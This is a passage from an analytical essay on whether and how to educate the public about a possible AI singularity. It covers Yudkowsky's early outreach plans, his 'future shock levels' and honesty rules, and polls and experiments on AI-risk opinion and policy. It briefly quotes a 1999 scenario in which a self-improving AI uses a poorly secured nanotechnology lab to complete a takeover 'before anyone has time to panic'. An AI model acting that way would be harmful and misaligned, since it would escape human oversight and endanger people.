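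The recruitment figures are more revealing than the marches because they show what people were reacting to. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the attack on Hugging Face, according to a newspaper report carried by Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and 681 people signed up in one week. Far more people apparently signed up in response to a forecast than to an actual incident, though the protests PauseAI held in three capitals that week may have brought in some of them. That number is also small for a group active in 17 countries.

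### Whether people already act on what they expect

Solomonoff's point that a prediction can alter what it predicts is easy to accept, but the effect is hard to measure. The Swing riots are a good example. Caprettini and Voth think some farmers put off buying machines because they expected trouble. So even before anyone had broken a machine, the expectation of riots could have affected which farms mechanised.

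Employers may now be doing something similar with graduates by not hiring trainees for work they expect AI to take over. This would fit the payroll data, which show fewer hires, no extra dismissals and little change in pay. It would also help explain why the decline came so early. But firms that had already automated the work would produce the same pattern, so payroll records alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

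Employers' stated plans don't suggest that they have given up on graduates. *The Capability Transfer* cites surveys in which the typical employer planned in the autumn to hire 2.4% fewer people from the class of 2026, but by spring planned to hire 5.6% more. Because employers' expectations changed direction within half a year, they seem less likely to become self-fulfilling.

There is more evidence about what workers and students believe about AI than about whether they have changed their behaviour. OPB reports that many recent graduates blame AI for their trouble finding a job, and *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a survey in 47 countries that asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Neither shows that anyone has acted differently as a result. A student who switches from accounting to nursing might be worried about AI, but might also want a nurse's pay.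 Similarly, households that save more in 2026 could be worried about AI, tariffs or a recession. To isolate the effect of fear of AI, a study would have to follow the same people over time and compare those who came to expect automation with similar people who did not.

### What slow mechanisation can tell us about a faster change

Loss of paid work has the best evidence of the ways AI could cause turbulence. The Swing riots show that machines can cause violent unrest when they take away a large part of people's income, and the 2016 election suggests that automation can change how people vote. There is some evidence that generative AI has reduced paid work, but only for young people, and whether AI is the cause is disputed. Very little unrest has followed so far.

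There is also some evidence for fear as a source of turbulence, since warnings seem to bring volunteers to campaign groups, but the numbers are small. The wage, riot and payroll data can't show whether frightened households could cause a recession, or what effect slow institutions, military rivalry and the loss of shared beliefs might have. The 1830s provide little evidence about forged recordings of politicians or technology that makes another country's missiles useless, because threshing machines created neither danger.

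A technology can spread slowly across a country and still arrive abruptly in each village. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, farmers began to adopt it quickly only after 1810, and the Swing riots came in 1830. But a labourer had winter work until his employer bought a machine, and the next winter he had much less. In this respect the riots are more relevant to AI than the machine's slow spread might suggest, at least for a town where one large employer automates its offices.

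Speeding up the past can also give misleading results. If the sixty years of Engels' pause had taken six, the gap between output and pay would have widened by about 4.5% a year, which workers would have noticed. But their real wages would also have risen by 1.9% a year, a respectable rate for a rich country today. The trouble, hidden by these averages, would have been that trades that declined over two generations disappeared within the length of one apprenticeship.

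Some differences suggest that AI could cause less turbulence than the threshing machine did. Modern states pay unemployment benefits, and most workers are much further from hunger than a farm labourer was in 1830. Job losses are also more dispersed and harder to trace to a cause. Threshers in one village lost their work together and knew which barn the machine was in. Graduates who don't get hired are spread across the country, and none of them can tell whether they lost the job to software, remote work or a better candidate. Caprettini and Voth add that newer technologies have often increased demand for skilled workers, which threshing machines did not.

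The most worrying difference from past mechanisation is that AI could leave displaced workers with fewer alternatives. Machines caused much less rioting near industrial towns, where people could find other work that was unaffected. If AI spread through most office occupations within a few years, an accountant who retrained as a paralegal might lose the new job as well. No historical case includes a machine that displaced workers from one occupation after another at that speed, so past mechanisation could seriously understate the unrest. The payroll data do not show this happening yet. Employment of young people in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%, so other work was still available in 2026.

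## The case for educating the public about the singularity

People can use an interim period to prepare only if they know they are in one. The first detailed plan for telling them came from someone who wanted the singularity as soon as possible.

### Supporters without opponents

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He was in a hurry because he feared that nanotechnology, which would build weapons and other machines on the scale of molecules, might destroy humanity first. He planned to use public communication to win active supporters, above all programmers to write the code and rich people in Silicon Valley to fund the work, and to keep anyone from organising against the project. He guessed that an article needed at least 1,000 readers to produce one useful supporter, or perhaps 100 if the readers were already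 used to radical ideas.

The easiest route to the singularity would have been for politicians not to interfere, television to ignore the subject and people who feared technology to worry about something else. Yudkowsky thought this was probably impossible. It would work only if nobody outside a technical minority heard of the singularity, or if those who did neither believed it nor passed it on. He argued that if his side did not spread the idea, someone else would, so it was better to reach people first with a favourable version.

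He thought this more or less resolved the ethical question of leaving "the average guy" out, since everyone would find out eventually. But they may find out too late to object. Yudkowsky also did not want the public to decide anything. He preferred not to address the general public until it became necessary or his side could withstand a public fight. He described the deepest choices about the AI as engineering questions that not even a vote of the whole planet should settle. He wanted goodwill from most people or, failing that, indifference.

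People often asked Yudkowsky whether his side should tone the idea down in case it caused panic. He answered that introductory articles could perhaps be milder, but there was no point in softening the advanced web pages, because hostile readers would accuse him of plotting the end of humanity whatever he wrote. On a mailing list in August 1999, he instead argued that a self-improving AI with access to a badly secured nanotechnology laboratory could finish the transition "before anyone has time to panic". This argument depends on a hard takeoff. *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) predicted "a madhouse" if the transition happened in public and took longer than milliseconds. He therefore hoped to avoid a long, visible interim period, but by late 2026 it was too late to do so.

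### How much to tell whom

Yudkowsky decided how much to tell each audience using a scale of "future shock levels", from SL0 to SL4, that he published in 1999. People at SL0 are comfortable with the technology of everyday life, and people at SL1 with its frontiers, such as virtual reality. SL2 adds medical immortality and major genetic engineering, SL3 adds nanotechnology and human-level AI, and SL4 adds the singularity.

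*Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, suggests that you can easily find your own level because the levels below it seem boring and the ones above it seem flaky. Yudkowsky explained in a mailing-list reply that the scale was meant to measure what people can accept calmly, not what they have heard of, so someone who knows all about the singularity and finds it horrifying is not at SL4.

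Yudkowsky's rule was that writers should not go more than two shock levels (SL) above their readers. Science-fiction fans at SL2 could read a concrete description of the singularity, but an article for SL1 readers should stop at nanotechnology and AI. He accepted that a jump of three levels might be unavoidable for the general public, because little can be said about the singularity without going above SL2.

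Leaving things out can easily become lying, so Yudkowsky added rules about honesty. Readers who later learn the full story should not feel that the introduction deceived them, and writers should state only what they believe and appeal only to emotions that they act on themselves. For example, a writer who expects superhuman minds to rebuild the solar system may be vague about how those minds would help people, but must not instead describe a few enhanced humans making scientific discoveries. He also thought it fair to present the hopes before the risks, as long as nobody used the hopes to argue that there were no risks.

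Yudkowsky was generous in letting writers stay vague, because readers will fill the gap with whatever future they can imagine, and writers know that picture is wrong. He considered this a poor guess by the reader, not deception. A stricter writer would at least warn readers that the full story is much stranger.

The scale also doesn't measure whether people believe a scenario will happen. In *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a former enthusiast describes being comfortable with any scenario without expecting it to happen. Careful wording might therefore make the singularity less shocking without making it more credible. The levels also become outdated. Human-level AI was at SL3 in 1999, but politicians and newspapers discuss it routinely in 2026, so the same article is now less shocking to readers.

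Yudkowsky later changed sides and now campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal describes him as a defector from the optimists and the godfather of the "doomer" camp. His scale also suits his new aim. He had noted in 1999 that future shock strengthens any reaction, good or bad. Writers should therefore keep the jump small to avoid opposition, but have a reason to make it large if they want to create it.

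### Crowds of advisers and machine teachers

In 2005 Vinge hoped that the internet, together with tools that amplify human intelligence, would let "very large numbers of thoughtful people" follow events as they grew more complex and offer safe counsel. He admitted that this might not slow the transition, but thought it might help researchers keep up for longer and keep some control. He thought humanity as a whole was already wiser than any single person, so involving more people would make decisions better as well as more democratic. He also reported a friend's objection that people carry millions of years of violent instincts, which might make amplified humans more dangerous than machines designed from scratch.

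The internet brought the crowd together, but a crowd also needs evidence, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's report left even very thoughtful outsiders with little of it.

Solomonoff expected machines to do the teaching, and to do it well, because a general theory of problem solving would probably also reveal much more about how human minds work and how to explain things to them. He was less open about self-fulfilling forecasts. If many people got hurt in one such forecast and nobody did in another, he suggested giving the machine ethical guidelines for choosing between them, or letting a human intermediary decide which to publish. Either way, the public would learn only what had been selected, and a company making the choice might well prefer the forecast that suited its business.

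Solomonoff's machines would also arrive too late to advise people on whether to build such machines, though they could explain each later technology. To make that decision, people have to learn about the machines beforehand and from each other.

### From learning to policy

The modern case for public education depends on a chain of five steps. People learn that a singularity may be coming, believe it, rank it above other concerns, and press for policy, and the policy then changes what developers do.

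The chain doesn't have to hold for everybody. Suppose half of all adults learn of the prospect, half of those believe it, half of those rank it highly and half of those press for policy. That leaves about 6% of adults, or 3 million people in a country with 50 million adults. These fractions are invented, but even with large losses at each step, the movement could be much bigger than the few hundred people who marched in London. The final step is different, because even millions of supporters would achieve little if developers could ignore the resulting law.

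News about AI does not always reach people. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman complains that no major news site put Anthropic's announcement of Mythos on its front page. But *Something Big Is Happening*, a warning that the entrepreneur Matt Shumer posted in early 2026, drew 73 million views, according to The Independent. Some of those views may have been glances or repeat visits. Still, reaching people is probably the easiest step in educating the public, at least if they only have to learn that some experts are worried.

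Persuading the public is harder, partly because experts disagree about what there is to teach. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI expert who lectures at Stanford, calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that owes its prominence mainly to science fiction. He compares it to the risk that aliens will land tomorrow. The comparison is weak because people are spending billions of dollars to develop AI, and there is no similar effort to bring aliens here. A layperson who hears some experts say there is a danger and others deny it can reasonably conclude that there may be one.

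People also judge the claim by who makes it and how it sounds. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes how many left-wing American writers have settled on the view that language models merely guess the next word, and so treat questions about future capabilities as closed. A New York Times essay, reported in Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, places AI among recent panics such as those over climate change and Covid. It argues that anyone who extrapolates from a rising trend to the fate of humanity will sound like a prophet, even if they want to prevent that fate.

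The best reply is to teach the claims about the singularity separately. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace is decent evidence that AI speeds up AI research. It is much weaker evidence that superintelligence is close, and hardly any evidence that superintelligence would kill everyone. Someone can accept the first claim and doubt the other two, so a teacher who presents all three as a package risks losing everyone who rejects any of them.

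People may also believe in a danger but give it low priority. After Hiroshima, the philosopher Günther Anders used the term "Promethean gap" for the distance between what people can produce and what they can imagine. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* applies his idea to AI, pointing out that a photographer can show a destroyed city but not the extinction of humanity. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) suggests more ordinary reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle with information unconnected to their own lives.

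The nineteenth-century "coal question", the worry that industry would run out of its only source of power, is a precedent. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), intellectuals knew the argument well but the public barely noticed it. Attention to AI has also risen and fallen. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how an open letter demanding a pause drew more than 30,000 signatures, after which people moved on and used AI for tasks such as planning their children's birthday parties.

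Some critics think the singularity should not be a high priority. An article in Scientific American argued that talk of existential risk draws regulators' attention from real harms to imaginary ones. But people seem able to keep both in mind. In a University of Zurich study, participants remained more worried about present harms even after reading about existential threats.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends that campaigners talk about concrete harms instead. This would probably hold people's attention better, but it could lead to the wrong policy. A law against faked videos, for example, would not slow AI research. A more promising reply is that the subject only has to be at the top of the list when legislators are making a decision. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* urges people who worry about AI to prepare for the next frightening incident, so they can explain it well while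 everyone is listening.

Even if the public presses for a policy, a few powerful people might still decide everything. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress, and his counterparts at OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". If the heads of the companies can't get a slowdown, ordinary voters seem to have little chance of getting one.

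Voters can remove politicians from office, which company heads cannot do. The companies also seem to care what the public thinks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the AI laboratories as in "full panic" about public opinion after the backlash against data centres showed how fast it could turn. *Defeatism as disempowerment* adds that companies will not correct themselves, because they have commercial reasons to put capability before safety, and that public pressure often leads to regulation. This is a reasonable case for public pressure in a democracy, but it is much less convincing for China, where the public cannot vote its leaders out.

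Public pressure could also end up serving the industry. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* objects that AI companies have set the terms of the debate and that journalists rarely question their claims. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." People who have to take the industry's word about the danger may also take its word about the remedy, which is a reason to improve public education rather than reduce it.

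Finally, developers might evade the policy. Yudkowsky, then on the developers' side, planned for this in 1999. He advised keeping copies of the work in several countries, being ready to move the project to Australia or China, and preparing for anonymous programmers to continue with encrypted code. A volunteer open-source project might have been able to do this. The most advanced models of 2026 need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide and slow to move, so a law would affect today's developers more than the ones Yudkowsky imagined. Development could still shift gradually to countries without such a law.

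### Whether publicity recruits competitors

Warning the public about superhuman AI might speed up its development. People who learn that it is possible may decide to build it or to invest in someone who will. Yudkowsky's early plan depended on this, since he wrote partly to recruit programmers and funders, and it seems to have worked to some extent. In 2023 Altman posted on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but he was in a position to know.

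The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes a similar point about the companies' own warnings. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay about the dangers of AI, and 17 days later Anthropic raised $30 billion. The timing is weak evidence, because a company can hardly arrange that much funding from scratch in 17 days. But a technology that might end the world must be very powerful, so warnings about it can also appeal to investors who hope to profit from that power.

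The worry that publicity would create new competitors was probably a stronger argument against it in 1999 than it is now. Every large technology company and major government already knows that AI is valuable, so one more public warning is unlikely to add a competitor. Telling people that superintelligence would make its owner immensely powerful does encourage rivals, but telling them that no owner could control it gives rivals a reason to hold back, if they believe it.

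### Anxiety

*Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026) argues that when a company admits a danger, people become more anxious rather than reassured that someone responsible is in charge. Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, was writing within days of Amodei's call for slower progress, which he read as an admission that people were losing control of the newest models. He welcomed a pause but asked whether anyone could develop and enforce safeguards that would keep AI under human control.

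That open question could plausibly make people more anxious. When a car maker admits that its brakes are faulty and offers to replace them, most drivers are probably glad to know. They would be alarmed if it had no repair to offer and kept selling the cars. To measure the effect for AI, researchers would have to compare people who had heard such an admission with similar people who had not.

Even if Gardels is right, silence could be worse. The attack on Hugging Face became public without a campaigner's help, and people who learn of a danger from an accident have good reason to distrust whoever hid it. Public anxiety may also be justified. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) criticises extreme rhetoric about AI and uses "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. An intense but fully justified response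 would also fit that definition, so calling people's anxiety a technopanic doesn't show that it is excessive.

Anxiety does the most harm when people can't act on it. Someone who has learned only that everybody may die by 2030 doesn't know what to do about that fear. If they also learn which decisions are still open and who will make them, they can write to a legislator or join a campaign.

### Education, persuasion and alarm

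Education, persuasion and alarm can be distinguished by what counts as success. Education succeeds if people understand the subject better, including the best arguments against the teacher's view, even if they end up disagreeing with the teacher. Persuasion succeeds only if people come to agree or to act. Alarm succeeds if people become frightened, whether or not they understand more than before.

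A single message can do all three, and campaigners do not always separate them. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026) describes AI safety groups that recruit online content creators to spread warnings. This is persuasion, because the groups choose the conclusion in advance. It would also be education if their videos explained how the systems work and why many experts reject the warnings.

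*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a bestseller by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is harder to classify as education. The book argues that developers cannot reliably choose AI systems' goals because they train the systems instead of designing them piece by piece. It concludes that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably pursue its own aims, and that people would be unable to stop it. The book educates to the extent that it gives readers an argument they can follow, check for weak steps and reject.

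The book also openly tries to persuade. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban superintelligence, and they put their conclusion in the title, which far more people will see than will read the book. On its own, the title frightens without explaining, and it leaves out the condition about current methods. On Yudkowsky's old scale, its six words take a general audience from everyday technology to life after the singularity.

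The book follows his old rules about honesty fairly well. Its authors appear to believe what they say, and the full argument reaches the same conclusion as the title. But those rules only require the book to be consistent with what its authors believe. Kaplan, an expert, thinks the risk is negligible, so somebody who wanted to be educated about superintelligence, and not just persuaded, would need to read both.

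Cymposium (2026), in *The Wrong Apocalypse*, reports a survey of people who had heard Soares discuss the book at a Harvard bookshop. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 70%. People who attend such a talk may well already hold that view, so the figure does not show that he persuaded them, or what they learned. The researchers could have tested what they learned by asking them to explain why somebody like Kaplan disagrees.

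## Whether informing people changes opinion or policy

Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so a campaign to inform them would address a public that already has some concern about it. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 American adults that the non-profit polling organisation conducted in February 2026. In the survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure.

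The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported almost the same figure in October, from a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

The attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's call for slower progress all happened between these two polls. Public opinion could have changed in either direction over that time, even though the results were 63% and 64%, because the polls differ in how many people chose an answer. Almost everyone in the October poll chose one of the three answers, while many people in Pew's survey said they were not sure. Among those in Pew's survey who did choose, 75% said "too quickly".

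Reuters and Ipsos have asked the same question since March, which allows a better comparison. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of their 1,277 respondents in September thought AI was having a negative impact on society. This was the highest share so far, up from 36% in August, but a three-point rise could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. Most people had heard the news, as 69% said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown.

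The only large change in Pew's longest series was a rise in the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. The latest figure comes from a June 2026 survey of 3,488 people (Pew Research Center, 2026). Three years of open letters and warnings have not raised the share, though somebody who came to fear superintelligence might not change their answer to a question about daily life.

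Answers to other survey questions have been less stable. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years, then worsened in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults in the same survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

### How much depends on the question

Support for caution depends heavily on the alternative that pollsters offer. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, and Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*, reports another Fox poll from less than two months later. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites an earlier result from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation.

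| When | What people chose between | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Slowing AI development down or speeding it up | 72% | 8% | *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* |
| December 2025 | A careful approach or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% | Fox News |
| Early 2026 | Use of AI is moving too quickly or at about the right pace | About 60% | About 33% | Bevan |
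| September 2026 | Safe and responsible development or staying ahead of the world | 73% | 23% | The Straits Times |
| September 2026 | Slowing AI down would be good or bad | 55% | 13% | The Straits Times |

Public opinion probably did not change by 20 points between the two Fox polls. Few people want to reject a "careful" approach, whatever they think of the current pace. The two September results come from the same respondents, so at least 18% of them put safety first but did not say a slowdown would be good. Almost a third had no opinion on a slowdown or did not answer. When the AI Policy Institute added more detail to its question, support for slowing down stayed at 72%, but support for speeding up rose from 8% to 15%.

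The best-known figure on superintelligence comes from a survey commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that organised a public call to prohibit the technology. The survey covered 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% say nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits this into 30% who think nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it once developers had shown they could control it.

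The institute also reports that only 5% support the status quo, which it describes as fast, unregulated development. That wording could put off people who are fairly content with how things are. The polling firm's own account of the results, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), gives a margin of error of 2.2 points, which covers only random sampling error and not the effect of the wording.

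As early as September 2023, 63% of voters in a poll of 1,118 Americans wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. The pollsters also worded the argument that America should build it before China in five ways, and a majority rejected it each time. Yet in a poll of 2,051 adults in September 2026, most people thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop AI completely, as CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports. Many Americans apparently want AI to develop more slowly and also want their country to stay ahead, which would be possible only if China slowed down too.

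People worry less about extinction from AI than about more familiar dangers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll in which 33% saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of hacking and 65% saw a high risk to many jobs. But "high risk" could mean a 10% chance to one person and a 60% chance to another.

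People answering a poll about AI are already thinking about it, because the pollster has brought it up. At the November 2026 midterm elections, voters instead chose their most important issue from a list covering politics in general. They put the economy first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026), and Republican voters put immigration second. A fixed list is a poor way to detect a new issue, but roughly nine in ten voters also called the cost of living a major factor in their vote, so AI was competing with a very widespread concern.

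Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that wants more regulation, cites a more encouraging poll, in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". This wording gives respondents a reason to agree, and the result doesn't show whether they would still prefer that candidate if they disagreed on another issue, such as taxes.

### What happens when people receive information

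Experiments can show whether information changes minds because they randomly assign who receives it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three University of Zurich experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines and short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

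The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, roughly equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the correction a few would probably appear significant by chance.

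The results were mixed on whether extinction headlines distract readers from AI's present harms. In the first study, readers of these headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points. The best evidence for distraction comes from the second study, in which readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third study did not replicate it.

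So existential warnings probably do not make individual readers care less about bias or job losses. But front-page space and parliamentary time are limited, so extinction could displace present harms there even if readers' own concerns did not change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see human qualities in AI, similarly notes that the experiments do not show how such warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

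Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up, so the effect could have worn off by the next day. They also asked some participants to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main article reports only what people believed about AI's effects.

Campaigners particularly want people to know how little time may be left. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of this message on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They told three groups that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and told a control group nothing. According to the abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about job losses, or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three messages increased concern about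 unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

ScienceBlog also reports that, on one measure, the 2060 forecast made people worry more about job losses than the nearer forecasts did. People may have found the distant date more believable. If so, the experiment might give a different result now, because AI agents can do far more than they could in March 2024. Menon and Zhang did not ask about slowing AI research, which people might support even if they saw no need for a basic income.

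Policy views can change without any rise in fear. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had some of 1,041 working-age adults in Britain use generative AI. Those who used it liked the technology more and felt no more at risk from it, but they became more supportive of progressive social policy. Changes in worry therefore don't reliably show whether a message has political effects. Another trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), randomly assigned people to different videos in June 2026 and measured support for AI regulation directly, but it has not yet reported results.

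*From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends talking about concrete harms, such as those to jobs and mental health, and supports this advice with a test of messages on 1,063 people. Its authors work for organisations involved in campaigning or policy. They may have preferred one message from the start, but they also had a practical reason to find out which messages work.

### An evening at Harvard and other discussions

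Headlines are a very weak form of education. A better test would give people time, an argument they could follow and somebody to object to it. The Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) came fairly close. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered the same survey before and after.

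The audience's median estimate of 70% covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and it was up from 50% before the event. That sounds like a big change, but people had to choose from seven ranges, and the median moved by just one range. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer at all. The change depended on how much people already knew:

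| Knowledge of the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall in the experts' estimates comes from two people, so it means little. The larger changes among newcomers are more credible, because all the groups started with similar estimates. But the survey had no control group, one of its two authors gave the talk, and people who have just heard a talk may feel some pressure to agree with it. The survey also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. When AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023 without that assumption, their median estimate was 5%.

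Newcomers also became more confident, by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. If the aim was education, it is slightly worrying that the people who knew least gained the most confidence from one evening with one main speaker, on a question that experts dispute.

Citizens' assemblies, which Pull the Plug demands, would reduce this problem. A random group of citizens would hear several experts and discuss the evidence for days. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, is a modest step in that direction. The programme usually gives people background material and arguments for and against a policy before asking for their judgement. It questioned 1,202 adults about AI in July and August 2025,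 but they answered online and did not debate with each other. A survey that records opinions only after a briefing also cannot show what the briefing changed. To measure that, the programme would have to ask the same people beforehand or compare them with a group that had no briefing.

### From opinion to law

The experiments support the idea that information changes people's beliefs, at least for the duration of a survey. They provide much weaker evidence that changed beliefs lead people to want different policies. None of the experiments tested how policy preferences affect elections and laws, so the evidence on that question consists of correlations and individual cases.

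New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and California's AI laws are the most plausible cases of public concern leading to law. In March 2025, Short and Casper surveyed 300 working-class adults in these three states about 18 proposals for regulating AI. A majority supported 17 of them, and 75% of all answers expressed support. Liberals were more favourable than conservatives, but 67% of conservatives' answers were also supportive. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months later, so people there supported regulation before the law passed.

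That order of events is consistent with legislators responding to the public, but public opinion cannot explain why New York has such a law and states with similar opinion do not. National polls show similar concern in most of the country, yet most states have no comparable laws. Democrats control the government in all three states that do, and California and New York also have many legislators and campaigners who regularly deal with technology companies. Public support may have made the laws safe to vote for, while other factors determined where they passed. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare states with similar politics but different levels of concern about AI.

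Public opinion and federal policy on AI have diverged. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage, and 67% of adults in the October AP-NORC poll disapproved of how he handled AI. A month later his party lost ground in the midterms. The shift was especially large among young voters. About seven in ten voters under 30 backed Democrats for the House, according to WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026), whereas the youngest voters split roughly evenly between Trump and Harris in 2024. People under 30 are also the most hostile to AI. In the October poll, 65% of them called it bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over, according to The Pulse of NH.

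Inflation and opposition to Trump would probably have been enough to turn young people against the Republicans even if nobody had worried about AI. About six in ten young voters said that one reason for their vote was to oppose Trump, and most voters of all ages said inflation had caused them hardship. Young voters were only about a tenth of the electorate.

Voters who did want to slow AI down had no obvious party to choose. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better at handling it. In the spring, Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania said either party could gain by convincing people it had the right approach. Doing so by calling for a slowdown may be getting harder for Republican politicians, who now have to persuade more of their own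 voters than Democrats do. By October, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, but only about half of Republicans did.

AI came closest to being on the ballot in local votes about data centres. The large majority of measures to restrict them passed, including 21 in Ohio, according to Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Some banned data centres or imposed a moratorium, while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. Voters decided these measures directly rather than through legislators. But people can vote against a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills without having any opinion about superintelligence. Although the votes are good evidence that local concern can produce rules, they are weak evidence that warnings about the singularity can do the same.

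The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticises Senator Sanders for using the local results to argue for a national ban on new data centres. Common Dreams reports that after the election he called on the "new Democratic majority" to pass such a moratorium, pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. He introduced his bill against superintelligence in September, so the November votes cannot have caused it. The votes may still help him recruit colleagues, since a politician can point to a vote more easily than to an opinion poll.

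Nobody has yet measured whether any of these laws or local votes has made an AI company develop its models more slowly. The Cato Institute presents Google's announcement of a $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia as a consequence of the mood in America. Companies usually plan investments of that size long before they announce them, so a few weeks of local voting are unlikely to explain it. But the example still shows how a rule in Ohio could move computing elsewhere without reducing it.

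### When officials learn first

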